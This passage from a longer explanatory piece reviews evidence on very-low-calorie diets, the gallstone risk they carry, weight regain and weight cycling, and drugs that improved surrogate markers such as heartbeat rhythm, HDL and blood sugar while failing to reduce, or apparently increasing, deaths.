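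Gallstones are a much more common harm. *Risk of symptomatic gallstones and cholecystectomy after a very-low-calorie diet* (Johansson, Sundström and colleagues, 2013) compared two diets in a large group of customers of Itrim, a commercial program with 28 centers in Sweden. Some had chosen a very-low-calorie diet (less than 800 kcal a day), which in this program was a liquid formula of 500 kcal a day for six to ten weeks. Others had chosen a low-calorie diet of 1,200 to 1,500 kcal a day for up to three months. Both groups then entered the same nine-month maintenance program.

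The researchers matched 3,320 people on each diet by age, sex, body mass index, waist size and history of gallstones. They then searched Sweden's national patient register for gallstones that had required hospital care, so they didn't depend on customers to report back.

| | Very-low-calorie diet | Low-calorie diet |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight loss at 3 months | 12.7 kg | 7.9 kg |
| Average weight loss at 1 year | 11.1 kg | 8.1 kg |
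| Gallstones requiring hospital care | 48 | 14 |
| Of these, during the first 3 months | 11 | 6 |
| Gallbladder removals | 29 | 9 |

The risk of a hospital case was 3.4 times as high on the stricter diet (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3), or one extra case for every 92 people who followed it for a year. Most cases came after the weight-loss phase ended. An operator that stopped counting at three months would have seen five extra cases instead of 34, and nearly 5 kg more weight loss on the stricter diet.

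The higher risk has two likely causes. Fast weight loss increases the cholesterol in bile, which can then form crystals, and the gallbladder empties less on a diet with very little fat. When Johansson and colleagues adjusted for weight lost in the first three months, the risk was still 2.5 times as high, so speed may not be the whole explanation. Customers also chose their own diets, so some of the higher risk could come from differences between the groups that matching didn't remove.

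Many people would accept this risk, because those on the stricter diet lost about 3 kg more over the year and more than 98% of them avoided a hospital visit for gallstones. People can weigh the risk only if they know about it, and Itrim had customers sign a form listing the known risks before they started.

### Does fast weight loss come back faster?

Guidelines have long recommended gradual weight loss, partly because many experts believed that people regain weight sooner if they lose it fast. Purcell, Sumithran and colleagues tested this belief in a Melbourne trial, published in 2014 as *The effect of rate of weight loss on long-term weight management*. They randomly assigned 200 adults with obesity to a 12-week rapid program or a 36-week gradual one, both aimed at a 15% weight loss. Anyone who lost at least 12.5% then went on a maintenance diet for 144 weeks.

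In the rapid program, 81% of participants reached the 12.5% weight-loss mark, compared with 50% in the gradual program. Among people who finished the study, regain was almost identical, at 70.5% of the lost weight in the rapid group and 71.2% in the gradual group. With dropouts from the maintenance phase included, the figure was 76.3% for both.

The comparison of regain is weakened because only people who had already succeeded entered the maintenance phase. The half who got through nine months of gradual dieting may have been more persistent than the larger share who got through 12 weeks. If so, that should have helped the gradual group, yet it did no better. A smaller Dutch trial of 61 adults also compared regain after rapid and slower loss of the same amount of weight. MDedge's *Slow and Steady May Not Win the Race for Weight Loss Maintenance* reports that losing weight slowly may not be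 better for keeping it off.

A newer trial in Norway supports rapid loss more strongly. Johnson, Borgeraas and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Rapid versus Gradual Weight Loss*, assigned 284 adults, 257 of them women, to one of two 16-week programs. The rapid program started at under 1,000 kcal a day and allowed more food in later weeks. The gradual program kept people 800 to 1,000 kcal a day below their estimated needs. Both groups then received the same 36 weeks of support to prevent regain. After a year, the rapid group had lost 15.2% of its weight and the gradual group 11.0%. Lean tissue accounted for about a fifth of the loss in the rapid group and about a quarter in the gradual group, so fast dieting didn't cause extra muscle loss in this trial.

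Johnson presented further results at a European obesity congress in May 2026. *Rapid versus gradual weight loss for achieving clinically meaningful obesity treatment targets* (Johnson, 2026) reports slightly smaller weight losses, at 14.4% in the rapid group and 10.5% in the gradual group. More people in the rapid group also reached a body mass index of 27 or less. But the rapid program prescribed a larger total calorie deficit, so its participants would be expected to lose more. The trial ended at one year, while the Australian one followed people for nearly three years after the diet. Participants had frequent in-person contact with staff, and Roede, a company that sells weight-loss programs, collaborated on the study.

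These trials don't show the reversal in the invented two-plan example, where the severe plan was ahead at eight weeks but behind at two years. As far as weight is concerned, it would have been reasonable for an app to promote the Australian trial's rapid program because of its early results. Most people regain most of the weight whether they lose it quickly or gradually, so regain is a weak argument against supervised rapid dieting in particular.

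Results from ordinary programs are less reliable than results from trials because so many customers don't return for follow-up. *A 54 month evaluation* (1995) followed up people who had entered a popular very-low-calorie program four and a half years earlier. The analysis covers 143 of them, but another 110 who had taken part in a previous round did not return. When asked to return, some of the 110 responded with hostility or disappointment and wouldn't explain why. An average based on the 143 probably makes the program look better than it was.

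### Supervised diet replacement for type 2 diabetes

The best case for severe calorie restriction comes from DiRECT, a British trial that used it to treat type 2 diabetes. *5-year follow-up of the randomised Diabetes Remission Clinical Trial (DiRECT)* (2024) describes 149 treated patients and 149 controls. Staff in ordinary medical practices stopped the treated patients' diabetes and blood pressure drugs and replaced all their food with a formula of about 850 kcal a day for 12 to 20 weeks. They then reintroduced food in steps and helped patients keep the weight off.

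According to the University of Glasgow's *Weight loss can put type 2 diabetes into remission* (2023), 46% of patients were in remission after one year and 36% after two, meaning that their blood sugar stayed below the diabetic range without medication. Only 26% of the patients in remission at two years were still in remission at five.

At five years, 11 of the 85 patients who had continued with low-intensity support were in remission (13%), compared with 5 of 93 controls (5%). The 85 patients had lost an average of 6.1 kg, and the controls had lost 4.6 kg. This comparison probably overstates the treatment's effect, because these patients had already stayed in the trial for two years and agreed to continue. A more convincing comparison includes everyone originally assigned to the diet, who were in remission at 27% of their visits over the five years, compared with 4% for controls.

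Treated participants also had fewer serious adverse events, with 4.8 per 100 patient-years compared with 10.2 for controls. A one-year follow-up would have exaggerated how long remission lasts, but it would also have missed much of the evidence that the treatment was safe.

### What makes a very-low-calorie diet safer?

Product composition is one likely factor. Collagen is a poor-quality protein, and there was reason to distrust it long before the 1970s. According to *Is There an Ideal Diet?*, a French commission found at the time of the Revolution that animals fed on gelatin didn't live long. Modern medical formulas use better protein and supply carbohydrate and essential fats, as *Remission of Type 2 Diabetes with Very Low-Calorie Diets* explains. In *Vigorous supplementation of a hypocaloric diet prevents cardiac arrhythmias and mineral depletion*, Amatruda, Biddle and colleagues (1983)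 found no dangerous heart rhythms in six women who spent 48 days on a low-calorie but otherwise nutritionally complete diet. However, the sample was tiny, and the study was shorter than any of the fatal diets, which lasted at least two months.

The diets' composition may not explain all the deaths. *Feasibility of protein-sparing modified fast by tube (ProMoFasT) in obesity treatment* attributes them to collagen diets without vitamin and mineral supplements. But all 17 people in Sours and colleagues' review took vitamins, many also took minerals, and two had used powders based on milk protein instead of collagen. Modern formulas may also put some strain on the heart. *Very low calorie diets are associated with transient ventricular impairment* reports that heart function weakened temporarily on such a diet, then improved.

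The risk also depends on the patient. *Cardiac dysfunction in obese dieters* (1984) reexamined the 17 deaths and found a strong correlation (0.82) between a lower body mass index before the diet and dying sooner. A plausible reason is that people with less fat break down more of their own protein. DiRECT accepted only patients with a body mass index above 27, less than six years of diabetes and no insulin treatment, so its low rate of serious problems may not apply to people who are thinner or sicker.

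Supervision helps only if it includes the right checks. Twelve of the 17 people who died were under some medical supervision, ranging from thorough care to occasional visits without laboratory tests. In DiRECT, staff stopped certain drugs at the start. A dose that suits someone who eats normally can lower blood sugar or blood pressure too far during severe calorie restriction. Staff also managed the return to normal food, the stage when several of the liquid-protein dieters had died.

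Modern programs changed the formula, the patients and the medical care at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to safety. Regulators have nonetheless set rules that apply regardless of how much weight customers lose. The US Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR 101.17*) requires many protein products sold for weight loss to carry a warning that protein diets below 400 kcal a day may cause serious illness or death. Regulations published by Justice Canada forbid advertising foods for very-low-energy diets to the general public.

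### Why early weight loss can't separate the two

In *Very low-calorie diets* (1993), a task force of the US National Institutes of Health considered very-low-calorie diets generally safe for people with a body mass index above 30 under proper medical supervision. The review also gives the typical speed of weight loss, for comparison with the fatal cases.

| | Fatal cases, 1977–78 | Supervised programs, 1993 |
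|---|---|---|
| Energy per day | About 300–400 kcal | Up to 800 kcal |
| Main protein source | Collagen or gelatin in most cases | High-quality protein |
| Typical duration | 5 months | 12–16 weeks |
| Medical care | From thorough to none | Part of the program |
| Weight loss per week | 2.1 kg | 1.5–2.5 kg |

The people who died had lost weight at a weekly rate within the range for the supervised programs. A rule that flagged unusually fast weight loss would have missed some of the deaths, including that of a woman who had lost only about 1.4 kg a week. User satisfaction wouldn't have revealed the danger either, because most of the people who died had been happy with their diets.

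The task force found little evidence that people lose more weight on less than 800 kcal a day than on 800 kcal. An app that rated diets only by weight loss would therefore score the two about the same, even though a doctor would have a strong reason to prefer the safer 800 kcal diet.

The man with the wedding told the chatbot that he had lost 6 kg and was delighted. If he is 1.80 m tall, his body mass index was 29 when he started, which is below the task force's threshold. He didn't mention his height, what he ate or whether he takes blood pressure medication, and a doctor would need to know all of this to judge whether his diet was safe.

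## Is losing and regaining weight harmful in itself?

Most people who lose weight regain much of it, whether they lost it quickly or slowly. There is strong evidence that regain cancels most of the benefit. In people with obesity, the evidence is weak that regain also does damage of its own and leaves them worse off than if they had stayed heavy, as popular warnings about "yo-yo dieting" suggest. The evidence is less settled in older people and people of normal weight.

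Three claims about weight cycling, the repeated loss and regain of body weight, are easy to confuse:

- Regain cancels the benefit of losing weight. To test this, researchers compare people who regained weight with people who kept it off.
- Cycling leaves people worse off than before they dieted. This calls for measurements of the same people before and after.
- Cycling is worse than staying heavy. This calls for a comparison with similar people who never lost the weight.

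Someone deciding whether to diet mostly needs to know how losing and regaining weight compares with staying heavy. A man who diets at 55 and has regained all the weight by 63 will probably have less muscle than he had at 55, but he would have lost some muscle over those eight years anyway because of aging.

### Who counts as a weight cycler?

Beavers, Neiberg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Impact of Body Weight Dynamics Following Intentional Weight Loss on Fracture Risk* that researchers have no agreed definition of losing and regaining weight. They studied participants in Look AHEAD, a US trial that randomly assigned overweight adults with type 2 diabetes to an intensive diet and exercise program or to occasional education sessions. Beavers, Neiberg and colleagues (2015) had used a different definition for the same trial in *Body weight dynamics following intentional weight loss and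 physical performance*. Both analyses cover people in the intensive program who lost weight in the first year. Swartz, Wood and colleagues (2025) used patient records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for *Weight Trajectory Impacts Risk for 10 Distinct Cardiometabolic Diseases*. A Finnish survey described by Diabetes on the Net measured weight changes in kilograms instead of percentages.

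| Study | Who counts as a cycler | Period | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swartz and colleagues | Lost at least 5% and regained it, at least once | 5 years | 54% |
| Beavers and colleagues, 2015 | Weight moved at least 5% in both directions | Years 1 to 8 | 38% |
| Beavers and colleagues, 2018 | The same with a 3% threshold | Years 1 to 4 | 22% |
| Finnish survey, "mild" | Lost and regained at least 5 kg once or twice | 10 years | 11% of men, 19% of women |
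| Finnish survey, "severe" | Did so three or more times | 10 years | 7% of men, 10% of women |

The Look AHEAD analysis with the 5% rule found more cyclers than the analysis with a lower threshold, even though a higher threshold should produce fewer, probably because it covered more years. The Vanderbilt rule requires only one episode, and the typical patient had 14 recorded weights in five years, so there were many chances to meet it. The rule also ignores the reason for the change, so a patient who lost 5% during pneumonia and regained it after recovering would count as a cycler. Only 9.5% of patients stayed within 5% of the same weight throughout.

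Some researchers measure variability and don't look for cycles at all. Seo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Body weight variability and mortality in older adults*, took at least four weights per person and calculated

variability = 100 × SD / mean^β,

where SD is the standard deviation of the person's weights. They set β so that people wouldn't score higher just for being heavier. A woman who weighs 66, 64, 62 and 60 kg at four checkups has a standard deviation of 2.6 kg. For a woman who weighs 66, 62, 66 and 62 kg, it is 2.3 kg. The formula therefore gives a higher score to the woman who steadily lost weight than to the one who lost it, regained it and lost it again.

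### Disease and death in two large cohorts

Swartz and colleagues used five years of weight measurements to classify 83,261 adults as stable, gaining, losing or cycling. They looked for new cases of ten heart and metabolic conditions over a median of 5.2 years, excluding anyone who already had the condition being studied. After adjustment for age, sex, smoking, medication, starting body mass index and other factors, cyclers developed heart failure at 1.54 times the rate of people with stable weight (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 1.82). The ratio was 1.28 for both sleep apnea and fatty liver disease, and 1.23 for type 2 diabetes. Heart attacks and coronary artery disease were not clearly more common in cyclers.

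The largest difference was in heart failure, but weight cycling may not be the cause. The rate was also higher among people who only gained weight (1.29 times) or only lost it (1.32 times). A failing heart makes the body retain fluid, which raises weight until treatment removes the fluid. Swartz and colleagues suggest that weight change may be an early sign of heart failure or a result of it. People who only gained weight had a higher rate of sleep apnea than cyclers did, so extra weight may matter more than fluctuation for that condition.

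The results are also limited as evidence about staying heavy, because half of the stable-weight comparison group had a body mass index of 27 or less, and only a little over a quarter had obesity.

Seo and colleagues followed 616,696 Koreans aged 75 or older for a median of 7.5 years, during which about 196,000 died. In the quarter with the steadiest weight, 34 per 1,000 people died each year, compared with 62 in the quarter with the most variable weight. After adjustment, the death rate in the most variable quarter was 1.62 times that in the steadiest quarter (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 1.64).

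Many people in that quarter were not weight cycling. By Seo and colleagues' counts, 64% of them lost more than 5% of their weight between the first and last checkups, compared with 23% of everyone else. The people who best fit the description of cycling had weights that varied a lot but ended within 5% of where they started. They died at 1.41 times the rate of people with a similar overall change but steadier weight, so steady weight loss doesn't explain the whole result.

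Illness could explain much of the rest. The link with variability was strongest for deaths from mental and behavioral disorders, a category that includes dementia. The rate of these deaths was about twice as high, compared with 1.26 times as high for cancer deaths. Seo and colleagues left out everyone who died in the first year, to remove people who were already seriously ill, but dementia can cause weight loss for years before death.

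### Why Magkos and Stefan doubt that cycling causes harm

The belief that weight cycling is harmful is based on decades of research. *The Weight-Inclusive versus Weight-Normative Approach to Health*, a 2014 review, cites the Framingham Heart Study, which followed more than 5,000 people for 32 years and linked weight cycling to higher death rates. *The Impact of Weight Cycling on Health and Obesity* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) concludes that weight cycling increases abdominal fat and inflammation in fat tissue.

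In 2026, the nutrition researcher Faidon Magkos and the diabetes researcher Norbert Stefan published a review of human and animal studies in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*. They found no convincing evidence that repeatedly losing and regaining weight in itself causes long-term harm in people with obesity, according to *Is “Yo‑Yo Dieting” Really Harmful?*, a summary from Stefan's research center, DZD. They accept that regaining weight reverses many of the benefits of losing it, but they think it returns people to roughly their original risk rather than a higher one.

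Illness can cause both weight loss and death, and University of Copenhagen's *Why ‘yo-yo dieting’ may not be as harmful as often believed* (2026) explains that many studies can't separate deliberate weight loss from loss caused by disease. Many also rely on self-reported weights. Someone who has just developed diabetes may think harder about past diets than a healthy person does, which would make their dieting histories look more different than they are.

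Aging can also make regain look harmful. *Long-term change in body composition following intentional weight loss* (Chae, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reports scans of 220 Look AHEAD participants at one clinic. People in the intensive program lost 9.9% of their weight in the first year, then regained much of it. After eight years they had as much fat as at the start but 6.5% less lean mass, which includes muscle. The control group, which had barely lost weight in the first year, also had 5.8% less lean mass after eight years. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Without the control group, dieting would seem to have caused a permanent loss of muscle.

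The remaining reason is total exposure to obesity, meaning how heavy people were and for how long. Suppose two men each weigh 90 kg. One stays at that weight for five years, while the other drops to 85 kg, climbs to 100 kg by the third year and stays there. The second man counts as a cycler under the Vanderbilt rule. If he develops diabetes, his time at 100 kg is a more likely cause than the cycling, but adjusting for starting weight would treat the men as equally heavy. According to DZD, several large studies found that cycling no longer predicted diabetes or cardiovascular disease once researchers adjusted for average weight over time.

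The two cohorts dealt with these problems unevenly.

| Problem | Vanderbilt patients | Koreans aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Illness that causes weight loss | Excluded most cancer patients, but couldn't identify deliberate weight loss | Excluded deaths in the first year, but couldn't identify deliberate weight loss |
| Aging | Adjusted for age, but not for frailty | Adjusted for age, but not for frailty |
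| Total exposure to obesity | Adjusted only for body mass index at the start | Adjusted for latest weight and used a score designed not to depend on average weight |
| Self-reported weights | Used weights from clinic visits | Used weights from health checkups |

Both cohorts avoided self-reported weights, but neither fully accounted for the effects of illness. The Vanderbilt data also include more recorded weights for cyclers (a median of 17) than for people with stable weight (10). This is a weakness because sick people see doctors more often, which gives doctors more chances to record a change in weight and to diagnose a disease. Swartz and colleagues adjusted for the number of weights, but that may not remove the whole effect.

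Magkos and Stefan have not shown that weight cycling is safe. Their review is an invited opinion article, they chose the studies themselves, and many of those studies covered only one loss and regain. Diabetes on the Net lists older people and people with large or frequent cycles among the groups that need more research. It also repeats an encouraging figure from the review, that 90% of people who eventually keep weight off had already been through several cycles. That figure includes only people who succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how many repeat dieters succeed.

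### How common is regain?

Look AHEAD has unusually good data on regain because staff weighed participants every year. In the 2015 analysis of 450 people who had lost weight in the first year, only 18% had kept it off or lost more by year 8. Another 44% were regainers, who had gained an average of 9.6 kg since year 1. The remaining 38% were cyclers, who weighed an average of only 1.4 kg more than at year 1, so for weight alone they did much better than the regainers.

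Compared with people who missed the program's goal of a 7% weight loss in the first year, people who reached it had 7.8 times the odds of later regaining weight rather than keeping it off. This doesn't mean they should have lost less, because Beavers and colleagues measured regain from the year-1 weight, and people who had lost the most had the most to regain. But an operator would be mistaken to treat a large first-year loss as a sign that it will last.

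People regain weight faster after they stop taking weight-loss drugs. *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (West, Scragg and colleagues, 2026) combined 37 studies with 9,341 participants. People who took semaglutide or tirzepatide, the most effective drugs in the analysis, had lost 14.7 kg on average when treatment ended. They then regained about 0.8 kg a month. At that pace, they would return to their starting weight in a year and a half. Blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar also moved back toward their earlier levels after people stopped taking weight-loss drugs. About half of people with obesity who take drugs of this type stop within a year.

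A randomized trial shows that stopping tirzepatide causes weight regain. *Beyond efficacy*, a 2026 review, describes the trial, in which 670 adults lost an average of 20.9% of their weight during 36 weeks on the drug. Researchers then randomly assigned them to continue the drug or switch to a placebo. A year later, 89.5% of those who continued had kept off at least 80% of the weight they had initially lost, compared with 16.6% of those who switched.

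The full return to starting weight is less certain, because almost all the follow-up on the newer drugs lasted a year or less. *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* describes a trial in which people still weighed 5.6% less than at the start a year after stopping semaglutide, and their regain seemed to be slowing. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, another 2026 review, notes that no one has shown that heart attacks, strokes or deaths rise again after people stop. West and colleagues' earlier review of diet and exercise programs found improvements in heart and metabolic health for about five years after the programs ended.

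### Muscle, bone and mood

Lost muscle may be a bigger problem for older people. According to Diabetes on the Net, lean mass makes up roughly 20–30% of the weight people lose through diet and exercise and 20–50% of the weight they regain. Someone who loses 10 kg, a quarter of it lean mass, and then regains 10 kg could end up with between 0.5 kg less lean mass than before and 2.5 kg more. But *Moving beyond the scale* (Reid and Bhasin, 2025) cites a study in which older adults consistently regained less lean mass than they had lost. A small permanent loss also matters more to someone who already struggles with stairs.

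The 2015 Look AHEAD analysis points the same way, but less clearly. At the eight- or nine-year visit, men whose weight had cycled had a grip strength of 30 kg, compared with 37 kg for men who had kept weight off. Women whose weight had cycled or who had regained weight walked more slowly than women who had kept it off, but only after adjustment for first-year weight loss. Neither result shows that cycling is worse than staying heavy, because everyone in the analysis had lost weight. Chae and colleagues compared the intensive program with the control group and found that people in the program walked slightly faster after eight years (1.19 versus 1.14 meters per second). However, the program also included exercise, and its participants were 59 on average when they joined.

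Bone may be an exception to the idea that regain returns people to where they started. The intensive program modestly reduced bone density and increased fractures of the hip, pelvis and upper arm. Some studies suggest that lost bone doesn't come back with the weight. In 2018, Beavers and colleagues found similar fracture rates in weight cyclers and people who had kept weight off (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.53). That interval is consistent with a sizable effect in either direction, and again everyone compared had lost weight first.

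Dieting may be riskier for people of normal weight, who also have less to gain from it. *The association between diabetes and hypertension*, which uses data on six million people, reports that weight cycling is more strongly linked to both diseases at a normal body mass index than at a higher one. The study suggests that dieting for cosmetic reasons may therefore be more harmful than dieting to treat obesity, though illness could distort this comparison too.

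Regain can also leave people feeling worse than before they dieted, even if their weight and blood pressure are unchanged. STOP Obesity Alliance's *Weight Regain After Obesity Treatment* (2026) links regain to depression, anxiety, shame and frustration. But depression can lead people to overeat, so it isn't clear how much of the distress comes from the regain.

### Why lost benefit is enough to mislead

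West and colleagues' averages show how far early results can differ from lasting ones. If people regain weight at a constant rate, the area under the line gives their total benefit after treatment in kilogram-years:

total benefit = ½ × weight loss at the end of treatment × years until it is regained.

One kilogram-year means being 1 kg lighter for a year.

| | All weight-loss drugs | Semaglutide and tirzepatide | Diet and exercise programs |
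|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss when treatment ended | 8.3 kg | 14.7 kg | 5.1 kg |
| Projected time to regain it | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 3.9 years |
| Total benefit after treatment | 7.1 kilogram-years | 11.0 kilogram-years | 9.9 kilogram-years |

An app that ranked treatments by weight at the end of treatment would put the average drug well above diet and exercise, but diet and exercise come out ahead over the years that follow. Semaglutide and tirzepatide stay ahead of diet and exercise, but their lead shrinks from nearly three times the weight loss to about 11% more kilogram-years. This rough comparison uses separate sets of trials and leaves out the benefit people get while taking a drug. Still, it shows that judging treatments over a short period can put the wrong one first, even if weight cycling does no harm.

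A diet's harms can also outlast its benefits. For example, if a person has their gallbladder removed after a strict diet, the removal is permanent even if they regain the weight.

Temporary weight loss may be enough for some people. The man with the wedding asked to be slimmer in six weeks, and he may not mind weighing 95 kg again by spring. Many others seem to mind regaining weight. In a survey of US adults cited by West and colleagues, 45% were interested in using drugs such as semaglutide to manage their weight, but only 14% remained interested after learning that people regain weight when they stop taking them.

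## What happened when drugs were judged by markers?

Drug regulators relied on early signals long before diet apps existed. They often approve a drug because it improves a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as cholesterol or tumor size. Some markers predict patients' health well, and accepting them has given people with cancer effective drugs years earlier. But some drugs improved their markers while killing patients, which researchers discovered by comparing deaths between randomly assigned groups.

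### Why regulators accept surrogate endpoints

A marker usually changes sooner than a patient's health does, and in more people. Researchers can measure cholesterol in every participant after a few months, but they may wait years for enough heart attacks to compare two treatments. Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) point out in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* that shorter and smaller trials also cost less, and that patients spend less time on a placebo or a useless drug.

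Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate endpoint as the main outcome, depending on the field and how the term is defined. They warn that these trials are often too small and too short to reveal much about harm.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts two grades of surrogate. A marker that reliably predicts clinical benefit can support regular approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval, a pathway that the FDA created in 1992 for serious diseases without good treatments. It works in four steps:

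1. The company shows that the drug improves the marker, often in a small trial.
2. The FDA approves the drug for a particular use, called an indication, and the company must then run confirmatory trials.
3. If those trials verify a benefit, the FDA converts the indication to regular approval.
4. If they fail, or the company never completes them, the FDA or the company can withdraw the indication. The drug may stay on sale for other uses.

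The accelerated approval pathway brings drugs to patients about three years sooner than traditional approval, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Some companies were slow to finish their confirmatory trials, and in December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a trial be underway before approval or within a set time afterward.

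### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

People whose hearts produce many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that drugs that suppress the extra beats should prevent some of those deaths. The FDA approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a dangerous fast heart rhythm, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Two years later, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing whether suppressing extra beats saved lives.

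*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that the participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor. Before the main comparison, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient, and they randomized only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded well by the marker.

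NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or one extra death for every 21 people treated. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

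Among survivors, fainting, chest pain, new nonfatal heart attacks and heart failure were about equally common in both groups. An app that relied on surviving patients' reports of how they were doing would have had little basis for favoring the placebo. Some other drugs have shortened patients' lives while making them feel better.

The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who received a placebo or no treatment.

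A much smaller trial of lorcainide, another drug for abnormal rhythms, shows how a marker can make a drug look good even when researchers have counted the deaths. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* gives the results at six weeks. Among patients with recordings, severe rhythm problems appeared in 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 people who had started lorcainide were dead, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The investigators called lorcainide an effective drug for abnormal rhythms and noted that they hadn't designed the trial to study survival. Their recordings left out the people who fared worst, as reports from satisfied dieters do.

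According to the 2026 review, the warning against using flecainide after a heart attack is justified, but doctors have wrongly extended the CAST result to people with quite different heart diseases. The trial didn't include those patients, so it can't show whether the drug is harmful or safe for them.

### Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol

People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. It also lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol.

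Pfizer's main trial enrolled 15,067 people with heart disease or diabetes. All took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 34.2 mg/dl (about 72%) in the torcetrapib group, and LDL had fallen by 21.5 mg/dl (about 25%). Neither had changed much in the comparison group. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) gives the clinical results.

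| | Torcetrapib and atorvastatin | Atorvastatin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,533 | 7,534 |
| Major cardiovascular events | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Deaths from any cause | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 49 | 35 |
| Deaths from other known causes | 40 | 20 |

The investigators planned to follow patients for four and a half years, but the trial ended after a median follow-up of 550 days. MDedge reported at the time that an interim count had shown 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the comparison group. The final difference was about four extra deaths per 1,000 patients. At that rate, a trial with 500 people in each group would have had about two extra deaths, too few to distinguish from chance.

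Nobody has fully explained the deaths. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, which could have caused them, but patients whose pressure rose more died less often than the others (0.9% versus 1.5%). The drug also increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium, and patients whose potassium fell more died more often. These comparisons came after the trial and are weak evidence, because patients who respond differently to a drug may differ in other ways.

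Evacetrapib, a related drug, improved cholesterol by blocking the same protein as torcetrapib. In Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues' *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, 12.9% of patients taking it had a cardiovascular event over a median of 26 months, compared with 12.8% on placebo. Better cholesterol from this type of drug evidently didn't guarantee fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib's extra deaths probably came from something else it did.

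### Did lower blood sugar cost lives?

Among people with type 2 diabetes, those with higher blood sugar have more heart attacks and strokes. ACCORD, a trial of 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease, tested whether lowering blood sugar to normal would help. About half the patients aimed for less than 6.0% on HbA1c, the blood test of average glucose, and the others aimed for 7.0% to 7.9% (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008, *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*).

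Intensive treatment lowered HbA1c as planned, to a median of 6.4% after a year, compared with 7.5% in the standard group. But 257 people in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group. In the intensive group, 352 people had a heart attack, had a stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 371 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. The investigators ended the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years.

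These results are less conclusive than CAST's, because other trials of intensive treatment didn't confirm the rise in deaths. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares the trials.

| Trial | Patients | HbA1c, intensive vs. standard | Change in deaths with intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 6.4% vs. 7.5% | 22% higher |
| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 6.4% vs. 7.0% | 7% lower, could be chance |
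| VADT | 1,791 | 6.9% vs. 8.4% | 6.5% higher, could be chance |

ACCORD and ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c, so the level itself may not explain ACCORD's deaths. The trials differed in their patients and in the treatment needed to reach that level. Dangerously low blood sugar affected 16.2% of ACCORD's intensive group and 2.7% of ADVANCE's, though investigators couldn't attribute the extra deaths to it. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that after about nine years of follow-up, deaths from all causes no longer clearly differed between ACCORD's groups, but the rate of cardiovascular death was still 1.20 times as high in the intensive group.

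Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowers blood sugar, is an even more disputed case. A 2007 analysis of 42 trials found that patients taking it had 1.43 times the odds of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). RECORD, a randomized trial of 4,447 patients, then found almost the same rate of cardiovascular hospitalization or death with rosiglitazone as with older drugs (ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16). But *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* notes that RECORD had too few heart attacks to settle whether the drug raises the risk of having one. The ratio for heart attacks was 1.14 (interval 0.80 to 1.63), so RECORD is compatible with the earlier analysis.

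European regulators took rosiglitazone off the market and the FDA restricted it, according to *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease*, which adds that the drug did increase heart failure in the RECORD trial. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that Duke University researchers reexamined RECORD's data at the FDA's request and confirmed its original findings. It is therefore not certain that rosiglitazone caused heart attacks, but its history shows that a drug can be sold for years to lower blood sugar before anyone has good evidence of its effects on the heart.

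### Why a correlated marker can mislead

A marker can predict an outcome without being a safe way to judge treatments. A heart scarred by a heart attack may produce extra beats and may also stop suddenly. The extra beats help doctors identify patients in danger, but suppressing them doesn't remove the scar.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989. The treatment must affect the marker, the marker must predict the outcome, and the following must also hold:

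probability of the outcome, given the marker and the treatment = probability of the outcome, given the marker alone.

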